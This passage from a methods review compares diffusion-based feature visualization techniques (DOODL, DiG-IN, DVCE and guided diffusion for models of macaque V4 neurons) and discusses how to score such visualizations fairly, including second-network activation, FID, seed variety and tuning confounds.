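DOODL has a clearer advantage in the human ratings, at least when the target is specific. In one test, a set of CLIP models guided the image by comparing it with a photograph of a particular dog, while the prompt placed the dog in a different setting, such as a bucket or the Acropolis. Four dogs, four prompts and six seeds gave 96 pictures per method. Three people judged each picture, and a majority recognized the same dog in the right setting in 14% of DOODL's pictures, compared with 1% of those from one-step guidance and 2% of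 those from unguided Stable Diffusion.

One-step guidance does less badly if a similar dog with significant differences also counts as a match. By that standard, the majority accepted 52% of DOODL's pictures, 25% of those from one-step guidance and 6% of the unguided ones. One-step guidance evidently moved the pictures toward the target without getting the details right. DOODL needed five times as many updates here as in the other experiments.

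In a test on unusual text prompts, five people compared pictures in pairs. On the prompts taken from Reddit, DOODL's success rate was 11.3% higher than unguided Stable Diffusion's and 6% higher than one-step guidance's. DOODL's pictures also did better when judged with a CLIP model other than the one that guided the search, by 2.6% on these prompts and 3.1% on another set.

The two methods nearly tied on aesthetic quality. Ten people compared 128 pairs of pictures, made from eight prompts and 16 seeds. DOODL won 48% of the comparisons, lost 45% and drew 7%, a lead of about four pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic score mostly rises with vivid colours and contrast, which a method can produce without a precise gradient. They also say that DOODL's tendency to deform objects probably lost it some votes.

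None of these tests gave the two methods equal time. In the time DOODL takes to make one picture, guidance could make about 150, and a separate network could be used to pick the best. Ordinary guidance matched a more elaborate method when Gleich and Schmidler gave both the same time, and it might do so here. Repetition wouldn't help if guidance never produced the target, and the 1% success rate for the exact dog suggests that it almost never produces some targets.

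### DiG-IN and DVCE

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with their earlier method, DVCE, at changing photographs into another class. In a user study with 30 pairs of results and 30 raters, the raters called 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's picture in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%.

The gap in realism between DiG-IN and DVCE is probably too large to be due to the choice of 30 photographs. But DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion and DVCE uses a different diffusion model, so the gap could come from the better generator. The methods also differ in the variables they search over, the text conditioning and the source of the gradient. Running DVCE's guidance on Stable Diffusion with the same prompts would separate some of these causes.

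Before the study, Augustin and colleagues removed runs in which the classifier's confidence in the target class stayed below 0.8. This is reasonable for judging how good the successful pictures look, but it hides how often each method succeeds. DiG-IN's attempt to raise the confidence in "face powder", which ended at 0.30, would have been removed rather than counted as a failure.

The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the pictures reflect the classifier. An image generator that did not use the classifier at all could score well on realism, and a picture that accurately showed an odd feature that the classifier responds to might score badly.

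### Guidance or a plain pixel search

The neuron experiment is a better test of what the classifier's side contributes, because it scores each picture with networks that didn't help make it. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used two kinds of network to predict the recorded responses of 1,244 neurons in macaque area V4, a middle stage of the visual system. One kind predicts from the features of an adversarially robust ResNet50, while the other, which has an attention mechanism, learned everything from the recordings. They picked 90 neurons at random from those for which both kinds of network's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the measured responses.

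For each neuron, two methods searched for an image that excites it. The pixel search followed a blurred gradient for 1,000 steps. The guided search used an ImageNet diffusion model, took the gradient through x̂₀, rescaled it to length 1 and applied it at a constant strength. Each method had three attempts with different seeds, and the best one counted.

Each guiding network was a group of five separately trained copies. A second group of the same design scored the pictures, and so did a group of the other design. The table gives the mean predicted response:

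| Guiding network | Scored by | Pixel search | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | same design, trained separately | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Robust ResNet50 | attention network | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention network | same design, trained separately | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention network | robust ResNet50 | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The first difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), while the other three have p-values below 0.0001. Guidance increased the response by 39% in the third row but only 3% in the first. The gain in the first row is probably small because the robust ResNet50 already has meaningful gradients, so pixel search works better on it and the prior has less to correct. If so, ordinary classifiers should benefit more from guidance than robust ones.

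Guided pictures drew a stronger response from the network with the other architecture in both cases, by 19% and 24%. The share of the response that pictures kept when shown to the other network rose from 48% with the pixel search to 56% with guidance for the robust ResNet50, but fell from 58% to 52% for the attention network. Guidance therefore strengthened the response in both the network that guided the search and the other one, but did not consistently make the pictures less dependent on the guiding network.

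All these responses are predictions. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect the pictures to drive real neurons at least as well as the older ones, but they didn't show them to a monkey in this experiment. The baseline also had no learned prior, so the result is stronger evidence for adding a diffusion model than for one-step guidance in particular. The PPAP researchers' failed ImageNet test suggests that adding the prior as a pixel penalty might not have worked as well, but nobody has run that comparison on the neurons.

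### Four scores for a visualization

The activation a method reaches is hard to interpret on its own because a unit's scale is arbitrary, so researchers should also report the unit's response to the photographs that activate it most. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* makes this comparison visually, placing optimized pictures for V4 neurons beside the best of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The pictures should also have equal contrast, because increasing a pattern's contrast often increases the response. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues therefore rescaled every picture to the same norm.

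**Activation in a second network** is the best available check for adversarial patterns, as long as the second network took no part in the search. The check is easy for a class output when another classifier has the same class, and TFG's benchmark used it. An internal unit has no ready-made counterpart, but the neuron experiment by Pierzchlewicz and colleagues suggests how to make one. A researcher could record the unit's activation on many photographs and train a simple readout on another network's features to predict it. The readout then stands in for the unit, much as both networks in that experiment stand in for one neuron. A low score would still be ambiguous, because the second network may lack a feature that the unit uses. It would help to keep only units that the readout predicts well on new photographs, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did with neurons.

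**Realism.** FID depends heavily on the photographs used for comparison. When Vaeth and colleagues guided a sampler toward baseballs, the FID against baseball pictures improved greatly, but the FID against the whole dataset of sports balls worsened from 54.4 to 69.6. Successful guidance should produce both changes, since the samples no longer include the other balls. Guiding a face model toward women had the same effect and worsened the FID against all faces by 5.1 points.

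There is no labelled collection to compare with when a unit's preference is unknown. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues instead used the five ImageNet photographs that excited each neuron most. This is a sensible substitute, but a method scores worse if it finds something those photographs don't show.

Realism scores are also comparable only when the methods reach the same activation. In Zhou and colleagues' two-dimensional example, even the soft target moved further from the prior each time the required average activation rose. A method's images can therefore look more realistic just because it used a weaker λ. The fairest way to report realism is as a curve over several strengths. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested strengths from 1 to 10 on 150 neurons, and the predicted response rose as the strength increased.

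**Variety over seeds.** Similar pictures from different seeds could mean that the unit has one clear preference, or that the prompt or the prior always leads to the same picture. *Dual-feature selectivity* contains a useful measure. It uses DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgments of similarity, to compare a neuron's ten most exciting images with one another and with random images. The result is summarized as

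d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within the top ten, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the similarities to random images. For generated pictures, pictures of other units made with the same method would be a better comparison than random photographs. If two pictures of one unit are no more alike than pictures of two different units, what they share probably comes from the generator.

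Whether a score describes the best run or all runs also matters. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues took the best of three attempts, which suits someone who needs one strong picture but doesn't show how often the method fails.

### What remains uncontrolled

The choice of diffusion model is the most serious confound when two methods come from different papers. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* shows one way to separate the generator's effect from what it is meant to reveal. The experiment used two image generators, BigGAN and DeePSim, at once to search for pictures that excited the same neuron in a monkey. It mixed the two sets of pictures at random during each session, so that changes in the monkey's state or the recording affected both equally. Each generator still had its own optimizer, whose settings could favor one generator over the other.

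The same experiment would be easier to run on a classifier unit, because a classifier can be tested repeatedly without fatigue. It would use two diffusion models in turn and keep the unit, the objective and the coupling method the same. Features that appear with both models are more likely to come from the unit, although two models trained on similar photographs may share biases.

The starting point also needs to be controlled. DiG-IN begins with a prompt chosen for the unit, while a guided run of an unconditional model begins with only noise, so a difference between their results may only reflect the quality of the prompt. In *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in their own pictures. They visualize groups of values that summarize the activity of many neurons. A deterministic sampler partly turns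 a photograph into noise, then removes the noise under guidance. Because no step adds random noise, a difference between two pictures made from the same photograph comes from the guidance rather than from chance. They also isolate the guidance from the rest of each method when they compare their objective with earlier ones.

Tuning is harder to equalize. Wallace and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 for DOODL and 5 for one-step guidance on the rare classes, and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues chose their guidance strength by grid search. The methods need separate settings because their gradients differ in size, but a method's inventors are usually better at tuning it than at tuning its rivals. Bansal and colleagues say that universal guidance needs its own settings for every guiding network, so using one default for all units could make it look worse than it is. A fair test would give each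 method the same number of trial runs on one set of units, fix the settings, and then score the methods on units not used for tuning.
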